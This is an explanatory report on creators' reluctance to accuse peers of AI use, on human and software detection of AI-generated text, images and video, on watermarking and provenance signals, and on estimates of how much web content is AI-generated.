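If fear of hypocrisy explains the silence, creators who don't use AI should criticise their peers more than those who do. Visual artists would be a good group to study, because 85% of those polled in 2026 refused to use generative AI, according to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). However, creators who use AI to organise files can still object to a channel full of fake doctors. Mercante notes that creators could reject AI-generated content without rejecting AI outright.

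The best-supported reason to hesitate is probably that AI use is hard to prove, although the evidence again comes from another setting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined accusations in online book reviews. Some reviewers called two books AI-generated that cannot contain text from a language model, apparently using the term to mean generic or repetitive. About a fifth of the accusations cited shallow or generic content, while only 11% cited visible AI output in the book. Suspicion was more credible when several reviewers reached it independently. Of eight such books, four also had supporting evidence, such as a phantom author or AI-generated images.

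A creator who falsely accuses a peer of using AI could face a legal threat as well as embarrassment. In England, a defendant who argues that a defamatory statement was true has to prove it, which would be hard without the accused person's drafts. The coverage of the MrBeast and Green cases mentions no defamation claim, so it's unclear how much this worries creators. The difficulty of proof also wouldn't explain silence about peers who have admitted using AI or labelled a video as AI-generated.

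Creators may also avoid criticising each other because they fear abuse from fans. The Green case offers little support for this, since his own fans led the criticism, although many others supported him. A creator who has always used AI openly might have more loyal defenders. Researchers could check whether people who criticise creators with devoted audiences receive more abuse than other critics. If they don't, the fear is unfounded, but it could still keep people quiet.

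Naming a slop channel may even help it, which is why Garilao thanks critics of his kitten videos for the engagement. The passages Tubefilter quotes from "AI Slop Is Destroying The Internet", a 2025 video by the educational channel Kurzgesagt, describe kinds of slop channel without naming any. Kurzgesagt may have wanted to avoid advertising them, or may have cared more about the overall volume of slop.

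Creators who don't want to give slop attention can still report it privately. DeviantArt, TikTok and YouTube all mention users' role in reporting inappropriate AI-generated content, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Creators who say nothing publicly could be making many private complaints. If they rarely report slop either, it would be much less plausible that they stay silent to avoid giving it attention.

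Others may think that how their peers use AI is none of their business. In Axios' *The AI perception bubble* (2026), Sam Ogborn, a creator and marketing strategist, calls the moral line "a very subjective question" that people have to answer for themselves. Someone who sincerely holds this view should be no more critical in private than in public. Hanson also leaves the boundaries to creators and their audiences, but he expects creators to be honest about what they do.

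Finally, creators may not criticise each other's AI output because they don't notice it. People interviewed about AI at work for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) hid signs of AI use to avoid being judged. One thought it "best not to agitate" older colleagues by mentioning it, though another described telling people outright that they had "just popped this into AI". Seven of the 17 students in *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) described shame or stigma around using AI. If creators hide their use for similar reasons, their peers will see less to criticise.

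### Who gets criticised, and who accuses them?

The best-known disputes mostly involve companies, products and famous people.

| Date | Target | Main critics | Complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | MrBeast's thumbnail tool | YouTubers and artists | Copying their work |
| October 2025 | Sora and AI slop in general | Green, Kurzgesagt and other YouTubers | Fake videos and soulless content |
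| July 2026 | Hank Green | His viewers | A suspected AI script |
| August 2026 | Guests at OpenAI's retreat | Viewers and other creators | Promoting an AI company |
| August 2026 | YouTube's new way of counting views | YouTubers | Encouraging more slop |

Only the Green case is about AI in a fellow creator's own videos, and in that case viewers made the accusation. When Green attacked Sora, he also said he had seen credible peers fall for its fake videos, but Tubefilter's account doesn't name any of them. We would expect this pattern if creators found it easier to criticise a company than a colleague.

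But we would also expect this if journalists ignored quarrels between little-known creators. Scientific American won't cover a creator with 4,000 followers who accuses another of using AI. A fair test would be to take a random sample of creators, large and small, and count how often peers and viewers accused each one.

Viewers have less to lose from criticising a creator than other creators do, because they don't need that creator's help to find sponsors and many comment under pseudonyms. Some also feel deceived, particularly if they follow someone because he seems open and human, as Plagiarism Today says of Green's audience.

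Data from X weakly suggest that audiences do much of the flagging of AI content. Chrysidis and colleagues found references to AI in about 11% of Community Notes, compared with less than 1% of users' posts. But we would expect corrections to mention AI more often than ordinary posts do, and the data don't separate creators from other users.

### The costs of silence and of wrongful accusation

A creator who criticises another's AI output takes most of the risk, while everyone who competes with slop shares the benefit. Creators would therefore probably criticise too little even if all their accusations were accurate. The harm depends on the content. Viewers may make bad decisions about their health if nobody challenges an AI-generated doctor who sells supplements. An artist may lose a commission to an AI-generated thumbnail that goes unchallenged, but this does very little harm to viewers.

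The harm from a wrongful accusation falls mainly on one person. Axios' *AI is entertainment's scarlet letter* reports that the author Jerry Falade lost a $2 million book deal in summer 2026 amid rumours that he had used AI, which he denies. The trade publication Deadline reported that the decision was financial, because any question of AI use might make the book and its adaptations impossible to copyright. The public evidence doesn't show whether the rumours were true. Drafts can help a writer answer such an accusation, but they can't prove that the writer never consulted a chatbot.

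Suspicion can also spread to older work. In 2025 Green and SciShow apologised for how a video presented knitting. After Green later admitted using AI for research, people began asking whether AI had written that video too, and he denied it.

More accusers don't necessarily make an accusation stronger. The book reviewers' suspicions were most useful when they arose independently, but the clip of Green went viral, so thousands of people may have repeated the same inference. Critics who rely on detectors to check scripts may also accuse the wrong people, because early studies cited in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* found detectors biased against non-native speakers.

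Harsh criticism may also make creators less honest about using AI. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists stigma and a low chance of detection among the reasons writers may not disclose it. Cobb writes that the reaction to Green turned ugly after he admitted using AI for research. Other creators could reasonably conclude that they should not admit to using it.

Critics can avoid much of this risk by focusing on faults that anyone can check. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight, so someone who spotted the mistake in Green's star video could point it out without knowing how the image was made, and Green could fix it. This approach won't satisfy people who object to AI-generated content even when it's accurate. They have to rely on creators' honesty or their own ability to recognise AI output.

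## Can people and software recognise AI-generated content?

Most people are only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-generated text or video, and results for images vary widely. Some people who regularly write with AI are very good at spotting AI text. The best detection software is also very good with long English texts but less reliable with edited ones, and video detectors often fail on clips unlike their training data.

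### How well do people do?

In most of these experiments about half of the items are AI-generated, so someone who guesses will score around 50%.

Early experiments found that people had almost no ability to recognise AI-generated text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy. Training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, a 2020 model, to only about 55%.

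People who often write with AI can be much better at recognising AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Four freelancers who never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five who often wrote with language models caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The majority vote of those five was wrong on one article in the full set of 300. They looked for words that AI often uses, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings, while the other four tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

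These five were not typical heavy users, because the researchers noticed that one editor did almost perfectly and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Even within this group, one person caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, the newest model in the study. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that how often participants used language models did not predict how well they did. Both results could be right if people learn the habits of AI text by editing it every day but not by using a chatbot for things like recipes.

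People's accuracy at recognising AI-generated images ranges from near chance to quite good. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data summary from the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults recognised images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also found 54% accuracy among 165 people, but Pavão deliberately chose difficult images. In Kim and Kim's *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 participants averaged 85% accuracy at telling real portraits from ones generated by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. All the real portraits came from one collection, so participants may have learned to recognise its look.

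Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) correctly classified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs, but accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. The average for AI images could therefore have fallen almost anywhere in that range, depending on which images the researchers chose.

Training may help people recognise AI-generated content. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University taught people to identify AI-generated faces by checking six characteristics, and some became nearly perfect at it. But such lessons can go out of date. An expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* says distorted fingers and other familiar signs have largely disappeared.

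In the largest of the video experiments, *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 US adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly identified clips as real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time, and did about equally well on both kinds.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar average accuracy of 60% among 87 people. Participants recognised 79% of clips in which AI had animated a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. The researchers used different software for each technique and only six clips of each kind, so Veo 3 may simply have been the better generator. Their averages don't support their claim that participants were biased towards assuming clips were synthetic, since participants called about 57% of AI clips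 and 36% of real ones AI-generated, which is slightly less than half overall.

In all of these experiments, people knew they were looking for AI-generated content. Someone scrolling through a feed may not think to check for it, but would also have clues that the video experiments removed, such as sound and the account's other posts.

### Do people know how good they are?

Xue and colleagues' participants expected to score 62% on average and scored 62.5%. But the weakest quarter were overconfident, getting 45% right while feeling 62% certain of their answers, and the strongest quarter were underconfident, getting 82% right while feeling only 67% certain.

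Some of that contrast is due to luck. Even if everyone had been equally skilled, scores on 18 videos would have had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was about 14. People can't predict how luck will affect their scores, so sorting them by score makes the bottom group look overconfident and the top group look modest.

Participants who used AI more, or considered themselves more knowledgeable about it, did better on the test but overestimated their ability by more. Among Russell and colleagues' freelancers, the four who performed close to chance rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the five who were nearly always right. Confidence therefore adds little to an accusation of AI use unless the accuser has a track record of being right.

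Overconfidence may also help AI videos spread. Xue and colleagues found that people who were too certain of their judgements were more willing to share videos they believed were real, and less willing to share those they believed were AI-generated. The study can't show that overconfidence caused these differences.

Surveys measure what people believe about their own ability to recognise AI-generated content. In October 2026, 43% of US voters said AI advertisements had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Tatar-inform's *Почти половина россиян не может отличить контент ИИ от реальности* reports that 46% of people in Russia said they could not tell AI-generated images, audio and video from real recordings. Neither figure measures how many people AI has fooled, because a voter who still believes a fake advertisement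 will not report being fooled by it.

### How text detectors work

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that it flags. Its specificity is the share of human-made items that it leaves unflagged, so a detector with 98% specificity flags 2% of human-made items. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs them chooses the cut-off for flagging an item. A lower cut-off flags more AI-generated items but also more human-made ones.

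Developers commonly build software to detect AI-generated text by training a classifier. They collect texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjust a model until its answers match the labels. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), it divides a document into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into an overall label.

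Binoculars, a free detector, measures how predictable a text is and needs no labelled examples. A language model estimates the probability of each next word, and the less likely the actual words are, the higher the text's perplexity. If every word had a probability of one in four, for example, the perplexity would be 4. AI text tends to have low perplexity because generators usually produce likely words.

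Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, is a poor test on its own, because an unusual subject makes even AI text hard to predict and stock phrases make human text easy to predict. The detector Binoculars therefore uses two language models. It measures how well one model predicts the actual words of a passage and how well that model predicts the other's predictions for the same passage. If the actual words are unusually predictable by comparison, Binoculars flags the text as AI-generated.

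Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on the articles they gave to their freelancers. The table shows the share of AI articles that each method detected in three sets of 30, and the share of all 150 human-written articles that it wrongly flagged.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to sound human | Human articles wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
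| GPTZero, another commercial detector | 100% | 77% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 73% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote of five experienced people | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

All three detectors were perfect on plain GPT-4o text, but GPTZero and Binoculars missed many articles by the newer model and most of those it had disguised. Commercial detectors have since kept up with at least some newer generators. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on text from three recent models, and both caught all of it. They also made no mistakes on 200 human texts, although a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would have about a 13% chance of flagging none of them.

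### What weakens text detectors

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough independent test in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, because they needed detectors' error rates to correct an estimate of how much of the web is AI-generated. They compared Binoculars with Open Pangram, a free version of Pangram's software, after setting both to flag about 1% of human-written test texts.

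| AI-generated items flagged | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English text, mostly from 2023-era models | 72% | 73% |
| Text in other languages, from 2023-era models | 36% | 15% |
| English essays and scientific texts that people wrote with AI | 94% | 34% |

Open Pangram detected 36% of the AI texts in other languages, while the commercial Pangram 4 detected 71%, so Open Pangram's low rate is partly due to its being a weaker product. A detector can also score misleadingly well when the test texts resemble its training data. When Visokay and colleagues excluded a test collection related to Open Pangram's training data, the share of fully AI-generated English texts it detected fell from 90% to about 73%.

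A detector's false positive rate depends on the text it checks. On web pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language, far above the intended 1%. The mistakes clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but this test can't measure how often it wrongly flags writing by people who have since picked up phrases from chatbots.

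Detectors are weakest on short text because it contains fewer clues. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters. Many captions and comments are shorter than that, so the study's figures may overstate how well detectors work on social media.

Editing can cause detectors to flag human writing as AI-generated and to miss text that AI did generate. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged most of the human-written abstracts that AI had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged more than a third. Both detectors missed nearly all of the AI-generated abstracts that had been rewritten by software designed to disguise AI text. An honest author who asks AI to tidy a paragraph may therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises a fully AI-generated text.

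Flagging human writing that AI has lightly edited is a mistake if the aim is to identify text written by AI, but correct if the aim is to identify any use of AI. Pangram and GPTZero have a "mixed" label for such cases, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting "mixed" essays as AI use raised the false-positive rate. For GPTZero, also accepting less confident labels made the rate about ten times as high.

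Detectors also give conflicting results. The newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI-generated or mixed. Even two versions of Pangram gave different results for 4% of web pages in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* The report warns against treating the result for a single page as definitive.

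### Image and video detectors

Image and video detectors rely on traces that generators leave in pixels or in the way things move. Developers usually train these detectors on collections of real and AI-generated files, and the detectors often do badly on files from generators not represented in those collections.

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, tested 33 detectors on 31 video generators. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random AI clip a higher score than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. After training on videos from one generator, Open-Sora, a classifier called I3D scored 100% on new Open-Sora clips but 65% on clips from Wan 2.1. NPR, a detector designed for still images, also scored 100% on Open-Sora but averaged 69% across 20 generators. It scored 24% on AnimateDiff, meaning it usually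 rated the real clip as more likely to be AI-generated. The researchers left out Veo 3 and Sora 2, so they did not measure how well these detectors work on the generators behind much of the slop from 2025.

High scores may also come from irrelevant differences between files. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, examined four collections used to test video detectors. A compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. In one collection, the researchers could separate real from AI clips almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.9%) by counting the frames of each type, without looking at the picture. The real clips were much longer, and the two groups had different frame rates.

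A detector that relies on such differences will fail when they disappear. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded all the clips with the same settings, the AUC for one detector's features fell from 85% to 60%. The same features distinguished two collections of real videos with an AUC of 59%. Social media platforms routinely re-encode uploads, so a detector that works on original files could do much worse on the versions that appear in a feed.

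Cakiroglu and colleagues also set several detection methods to flag 5% of the real clips in one collection as AI-generated, then tested them on real clips from other collections. Four of the methods flagged at least 15% of another collection, and sometimes all of it. Adjusting the cut-off for the new collection restored the rate to about 5%, but the methods then caught fewer AI clips. Detectors for still images have similar problems, and Cakiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such detectors had learned to recognise file compression and image size.

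People can still beat software in some cases. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people judged real clips and clips that AI had wholly or partly altered. They were right 75% of the time, more often than any automated method tested.

### Provenance signals

A provenance signal records a file's origin when someone creates or edits it, which avoids guesswork. C2PA, an industry standard, stores this record as metadata. Software that supports C2PA records which tool made the file and what changes followed, adds a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. A checker can then tell whether anyone has altered the file or the record since then.

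A valid C2PA record is good evidence that a particular tool made the file, but a missing record is weak evidence about the file's origin, because screenshots don't copy the metadata, many platforms and editing programs remove it, and many cameras never add it. People also have to read the record's details to tell AI-generated content from AI-assisted content. For example, a photo may have a record that mentions AI because the photographer used it to remove a speck of dust.

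An invisible watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive the loss of metadata. The generator makes tiny changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but matching software can find. Sarfraz and colleagues note that Google's Veo 3, for example, adds a watermark called SynthID to its videos. Heavy compression, cropping or editing can weaken a watermark.

A text generator can hide a watermark in its choice of words. At each step, a secret key might mark half of the possible next words as favoured. An ordinary writer would choose favoured words about 50% of the time, while the generator might choose them 70% of the time. A 200-word generated text would then contain about 140 favoured words, which an ordinary writer would reach less than once in ten million texts. A 20-word generated caption would contain only about 14, and about 6% of ordinary captions would have at least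 that many. Rewriting the text replaces some of the favoured words and makes the pattern harder to find.

Russell and colleagues point out that watermarks need the cooperation of whoever provides the generator. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. SynthID's checker also can't identify AI-generated videos from companies that don't use SynthID. A fair measure of a watermark's sensitivity would therefore include AI content that never had one, but developers may prefer to report how often they detect watermarks they know are there. Platforms also may not check for watermarks or tell users about them.

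### What a flag means when AI content is rare

People who see a flag usually want to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how common AI-generated content is among the posts checked, as well as on sensitivity and specificity.

Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and use it on 1,000 posts.

| | 100 posts are AI-generated | 10 posts are AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
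| Correct flags (90% of AI posts) | 90 | 9 |
| False flags (2% of human posts) | 18 | about 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | about 31% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second, there are so many more human posts that even a 2% error rate produces twice as many false flags as correct ones. In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are AI-generated, then:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

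When AI content is rare, better specificity raises the share of correct flags far more than better sensitivity does. If the detector in the second column caught all 10 AI posts, that share would rise only from 31% to 34%. If it instead wrongly flagged only one human post in 10,000, about the rate Pangram 4 achieved on old web pages, the share would rise to 99%.

Using two detectors can also help, provided they make different mistakes. If two detectors each have 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and their errors are unrelated, a moderator who acts only when both flag a post will catch 81% of AI posts and wrongly flag 0.04% of human ones. With 10 AI posts in 1,000, about 95% of the joint flags would be right. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram and Binoculars make nearly unrelated mistakes on human English text. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same 1.77 million old pages,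 compared with the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Two versions of Pangram would be a worse pair because they tend to miss the same AI texts.

The same arithmetic applies to accusations against creators. If a detector flags an account that posts 70 videos a day, the flag is probably right, because most such accounts use AI. The same score from the same detector is much weaker evidence against one script by someone who has written without AI for years.

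### Can software recognise slop?

Even a perfect AI detector would not separate slop from good content, because it would flag a careful explainer that someone planned and checked but had AI write, and pass clickbait that a person wrote.

In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the question was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case. In an experiment cited in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, readers recognised AI poems only 46.6% of the time and rated them above human poems for rhythm and beauty.

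A slop filter would have to score quality directly, which has proved much harder than recognising AI text. Shaib and colleagues, whose editors disagreed so much about which texts were slop, tried to predict the editors' labels from measurable features such as repetition, readability, word length and sentence structure. Sentence structure worked best, with an AUC of 64% or 68% depending on the statistical method. That is better than guessing, but a filter this weak would remove a lot of good writing along with the slop.

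Asking AI to find specific flaws didn't work much better. When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one kind of flaw at a time, it found flaws in 80% of the news articles, close to the editors' 82%. But it identified the flawed articles about as well as a program that picked 80% of them at random would. The editors had marked 81% of the articles GPT-5 picked, and GPT-5 picked 83% of those the editors had marked. For the random program, those figures would be about 82% and 80%. GPT-5 also highlighted mostly different passages from the editors. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did better, but only about a third of the text it highlighted matched the editors' choices.

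Newer models may judge writing better, but software trained on people's preferences can learn to reward the wrong qualities. Shaib and colleagues cite research in which models that score writing gave too much weight to length, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A platform that ranked posts by such scores could promote the padded writing that the editors called slop.

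## How much online content is AI-generated, and how much of it do people see?

Estimates of how much online content is AI-generated range from under 10% to nearly 75%, largely because they measure different things. Suppose a website has 1,000 pages, 200 of them added this year, and AI wrote 100 of the new pages and none of the older ones. AI wrote 10% of all the site's pages and 50% of this year's. If the AI pages get 20 of every 1,000 views, they make up 2% of what visitors see.

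Estimates also depend on what counts as AI content. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, reported in 2025 that 74% of new web pages included AI-generated text. It classed only 2.5% of new pages as purely AI-generated, so nearly all of the 74% mixed human and AI writing.

Visokay and colleagues and Pew Research Center have estimated how much of the whole web is AI-generated. For new content, the marketing agency Graphite studied articles, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports, and He and Govindan studied whole websites in *DeGenTWeb* (2026). Other figures cover US newspapers and songs uploaded to the streaming service Deezer. The evidence on how much of it people see comes mainly from two companies, Kapwing and Pangram. Pangram published its data in *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*.

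| Study | Date of data | Sample | What counts as AI | Detector | Funding and interests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | Web pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | AI-generated or AI-edited text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | Templeton World Charity Foundation and US public grants; free credits from Pangram | 24% of existing pages |
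| Pew Research Center | July 2026 | 10,000 English web pages | Signs of AI writing or substantial editing | Open Pangram | Pew, a non-profit | 10% of existing pages; 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release |
| Graphite | Early 2026 | English articles | Mainly AI-generated | Average detector score | Graphite, a marketing agency | Nearly 50% of new articles |
| He and Govindan | First half of 2026 | 2,839 newly archived English websites | Most of the site's prose is AI-generated | Binoculars | US National Science Foundation, Amazon and Midas Intelligence | 20.9% of new sites |
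| US newspaper study | Summer 2025 | 186,000 articles from 1,500 papers | Any detected AI use | Pangram | Pangram's chief executive is a co-author | 9% of new articles |
| Deezer | November 2025 | Songs uploaded each day | Fully AI-generated | Deezer's own | Deezer | 34% of new songs |
| Pangram | April to June 2026 | 1 million posts of at least 50 words, seen by users of its browser extension | Flagged as AI-generated | Pangram 3.3 | Pangram, which sells detectors | 13.8% of posts seen |
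| Kapwing | 2025 | 500 YouTube Shorts shown to one new account | AI slop | Human judgement | Kapwing, which sells video tools | 21% of videos shown |

### The web as a whole

The most thorough estimate for the web comes from Visokay and colleagues in October 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public web pages roughly once a month, using 71 crawls from between January 2019 and August 2026. The sample covers every language but leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words).

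AI had generated or edited text on about 24% of these pages in August 2026, up from about 2% at the end of 2021. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It includes some AI-assisted content, so a page that someone wrote and then asked ChatGPT to tidy may count.

AI text is most common on obscure websites. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups using PageRank, a score that rises when many sites link to a site, especially if those sites are well connected. AI text appears on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The share rises steadily to 27.5% in the least-connected group. The two least-connected groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, hold about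 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since the end of 2021. Small businesses may use AI more because they can't afford a copywriter, though the study didn't test this explanation.

The differences between kinds of website are even larger. The share is 29.5% for addresses ending in .com, 14.6% for .org, and about 6% for .edu and .gov. These gaps shrink only a little when the researchers adjust for language, length and links, so factors such as .com pages more often being in English seem to explain little of the difference.

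Common Crawl can't save pages behind a login or inside an app, and many sites block it. This excludes most large social media platforms, so the 24% figure is very weak evidence about posts on Facebook or TikTok.

### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's raw results give the share of pages it flags, which can be higher or lower than the share that AI actually wrote. Flags come from AI pages that the detector catches and human pages that it gets wrong:

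flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The share of pages a detector flags as AI-generated can be higher or lower than the true share, and a researcher who doesn't know the detector's error rates can't tell how to correct it. For example, if a detector flags 10% of all pages, and it catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 3% of human pages, the true share is 0.07 / 0.77, or 9.1%. The raw result is too high because the detector wrongly flags more human pages than it misses AI pages. If it instead catches 60% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human pages, the true share is 0.09 / 0.59, or 15.3%, and the raw result is much too low because the detector misses so many AI pages.

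Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated specificity from web pages saved before 2022, when almost every flag had to be a mistake, and sensitivity from collections of text known to be AI-generated. They allowed both error rates to differ between detectors and languages, and specificity to vary also with a page's length, links and type of address. They used a statistical model to estimate the error rates and the true share together, which gave a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4% for the true share.

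The estimate is considerably more uncertain than that range suggests. Most of the other versions of the model the researchers tried gave between 22% and 24%, but all of these assumed that the detectors' error rates changed once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. In a small pilot, the researchers let specificity change gradually instead, and the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much change they allowed. If a detector flags more pages each month, it is impossible to tell from the flags alone whether AI is writing more of them or people are picking up habits that the detector mistakes for AI.

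The estimate also depends almost entirely on one detector, Open Pangram. Binoculars, the second detector, caught 73% of AI text in one standard test but did little better than chance on real web pages. In the latest crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, so it is a much weaker check than the use of two detectors suggests. Pangram gave the researchers free credits for its commercial detector, but they say the company didn't direct their decisions or review the paper.

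Some evidence for the upward trend doesn't depend on AI detectors. Pew Research Center counted stylistic habits on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but remained rare. People who read a lot of AI text may have picked up these habits, so the counts can't show how many pages AI wrote.

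### Why Pew's estimate is lower

Pew flagged only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, even though it used the same archive and free detector as Visokay and colleagues. The one-month difference between the studies explains less than a percentage point of the gap in their results.

Visokay and colleagues estimated that AI had generated or edited text on 32.8% of English-only pages, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain, partly because Open Pangram was the only detector they used on those pages. Pew's 10% should therefore be compared with 33% rather than 24%, which makes the gap harder to explain.

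Short pages probably explain most of the gap between Visokay and colleagues' 33% and Pew's 10%. Visokay and colleagues set a minimum length that excluded about 42% of the pages in the archive, including many with little besides menus or a login form. Pew had no minimum. If 58% of English pages are long enough, AI text appears on 33% of those, and the detector flags none of the shorter pages, then the measured share across all English pages would be about 19%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages. Pew's 10% is below that range, so short pages can't explain the whole gap, although Visokay and colleagues describe the range as bracketing Pew's figure.

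The cut-off for flagging a page may explain some of the rest. Open Pangram scores each page from 0 to 1, and Pew Research Center counted pages that scored at least 0.2, a cut-off it chose to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, so Pew's setting seems stricter, which means fewer false flags but more missed AI text. Pew also gave the detector all the text on a page, which can include menus and footers that dilute the main text.

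Pew didn't correct its result for detection errors. If its specificity was 99% and its sensitivity 72%, as Open Pangram's were in one test of English text, the correction would raise the estimate from 10% to about 13%. A stricter cut-off would lower the sensitivity and require a larger correction.

The 33% figure is the more relevant estimate of how much of the English text people might read on the web involves AI, because pages with no real text can't contain AI writing. But the two studies agree on where AI text is common. Pew also found the highest share on .com pages, about half as much on .org pages, and very little on .edu and .gov pages.

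### New articles and websites

AI's share of new content is higher than its share of everything online, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Among the pages in Pew's July 2026 sample that carried a date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a typical crawl have a readable date, so this figure comes from at most about 1,500 pages. Blog posts and news articles probably carry dates more often than restaurant home pages do, so the dated pages may be unrepresentative. Dolezal and colleagues also found about 35% for newly archived websites, but both studies used a Pangram detector, so they could share the same errors.

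Graphite's figure for articles is higher than Pew's, even though Graphite counts only articles that are mainly AI-generated and Pew also counts substantial AI editing. The share of news articles, blog posts and listicles that are mainly AI-generated has stayed near 50% for more than a year, according to Axios. Graphite's figure may be higher because many articles exist mainly to attract visitors from search engines, and companies can easily use AI to write them.

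Graphite's plateau seems to conflict with Visokay and colleagues' finding that growth has sped up. AI's share of all pages can grow while its share of new pages stays flat. For example, if AI wrote 240 of 1,000 existing pages and half of the next 100, its overall share would rise from 24% to 26%. But if new pages stayed at 50%, that growth should slow as the overall share approached 50%, so it wouldn't explain the speed-up. AI use may still be rising on pages that Graphite doesn't count, such as product descriptions. The plateau could also be partly an illusion if detectors miss more text from newer models.

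He and Govindan found good evidence that detectors can create such an illusion. Their system, DeGenTWeb, classifies whole websites instead of single pages. It takes 15 pages of English prose from a site, excluding pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site, and scores each page with the detector Binoculars. It then compares the distribution of scores with the distributions for known human and AI sites. Binoculars often misclassifies a single page, but most of its errors cancel out over 15 pages. In tests, DeGenTWeb wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human sites and missed about 2% of AI sites.

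AI text dominated 7.3% of 117,069 sites sampled from crawls between 2020 and July 2026. With sites grouped by the date of their earliest saved page in the sample, the share rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 25.0% in the first half of 2025. It then dipped, and was 20.9% in the first half of 2026.

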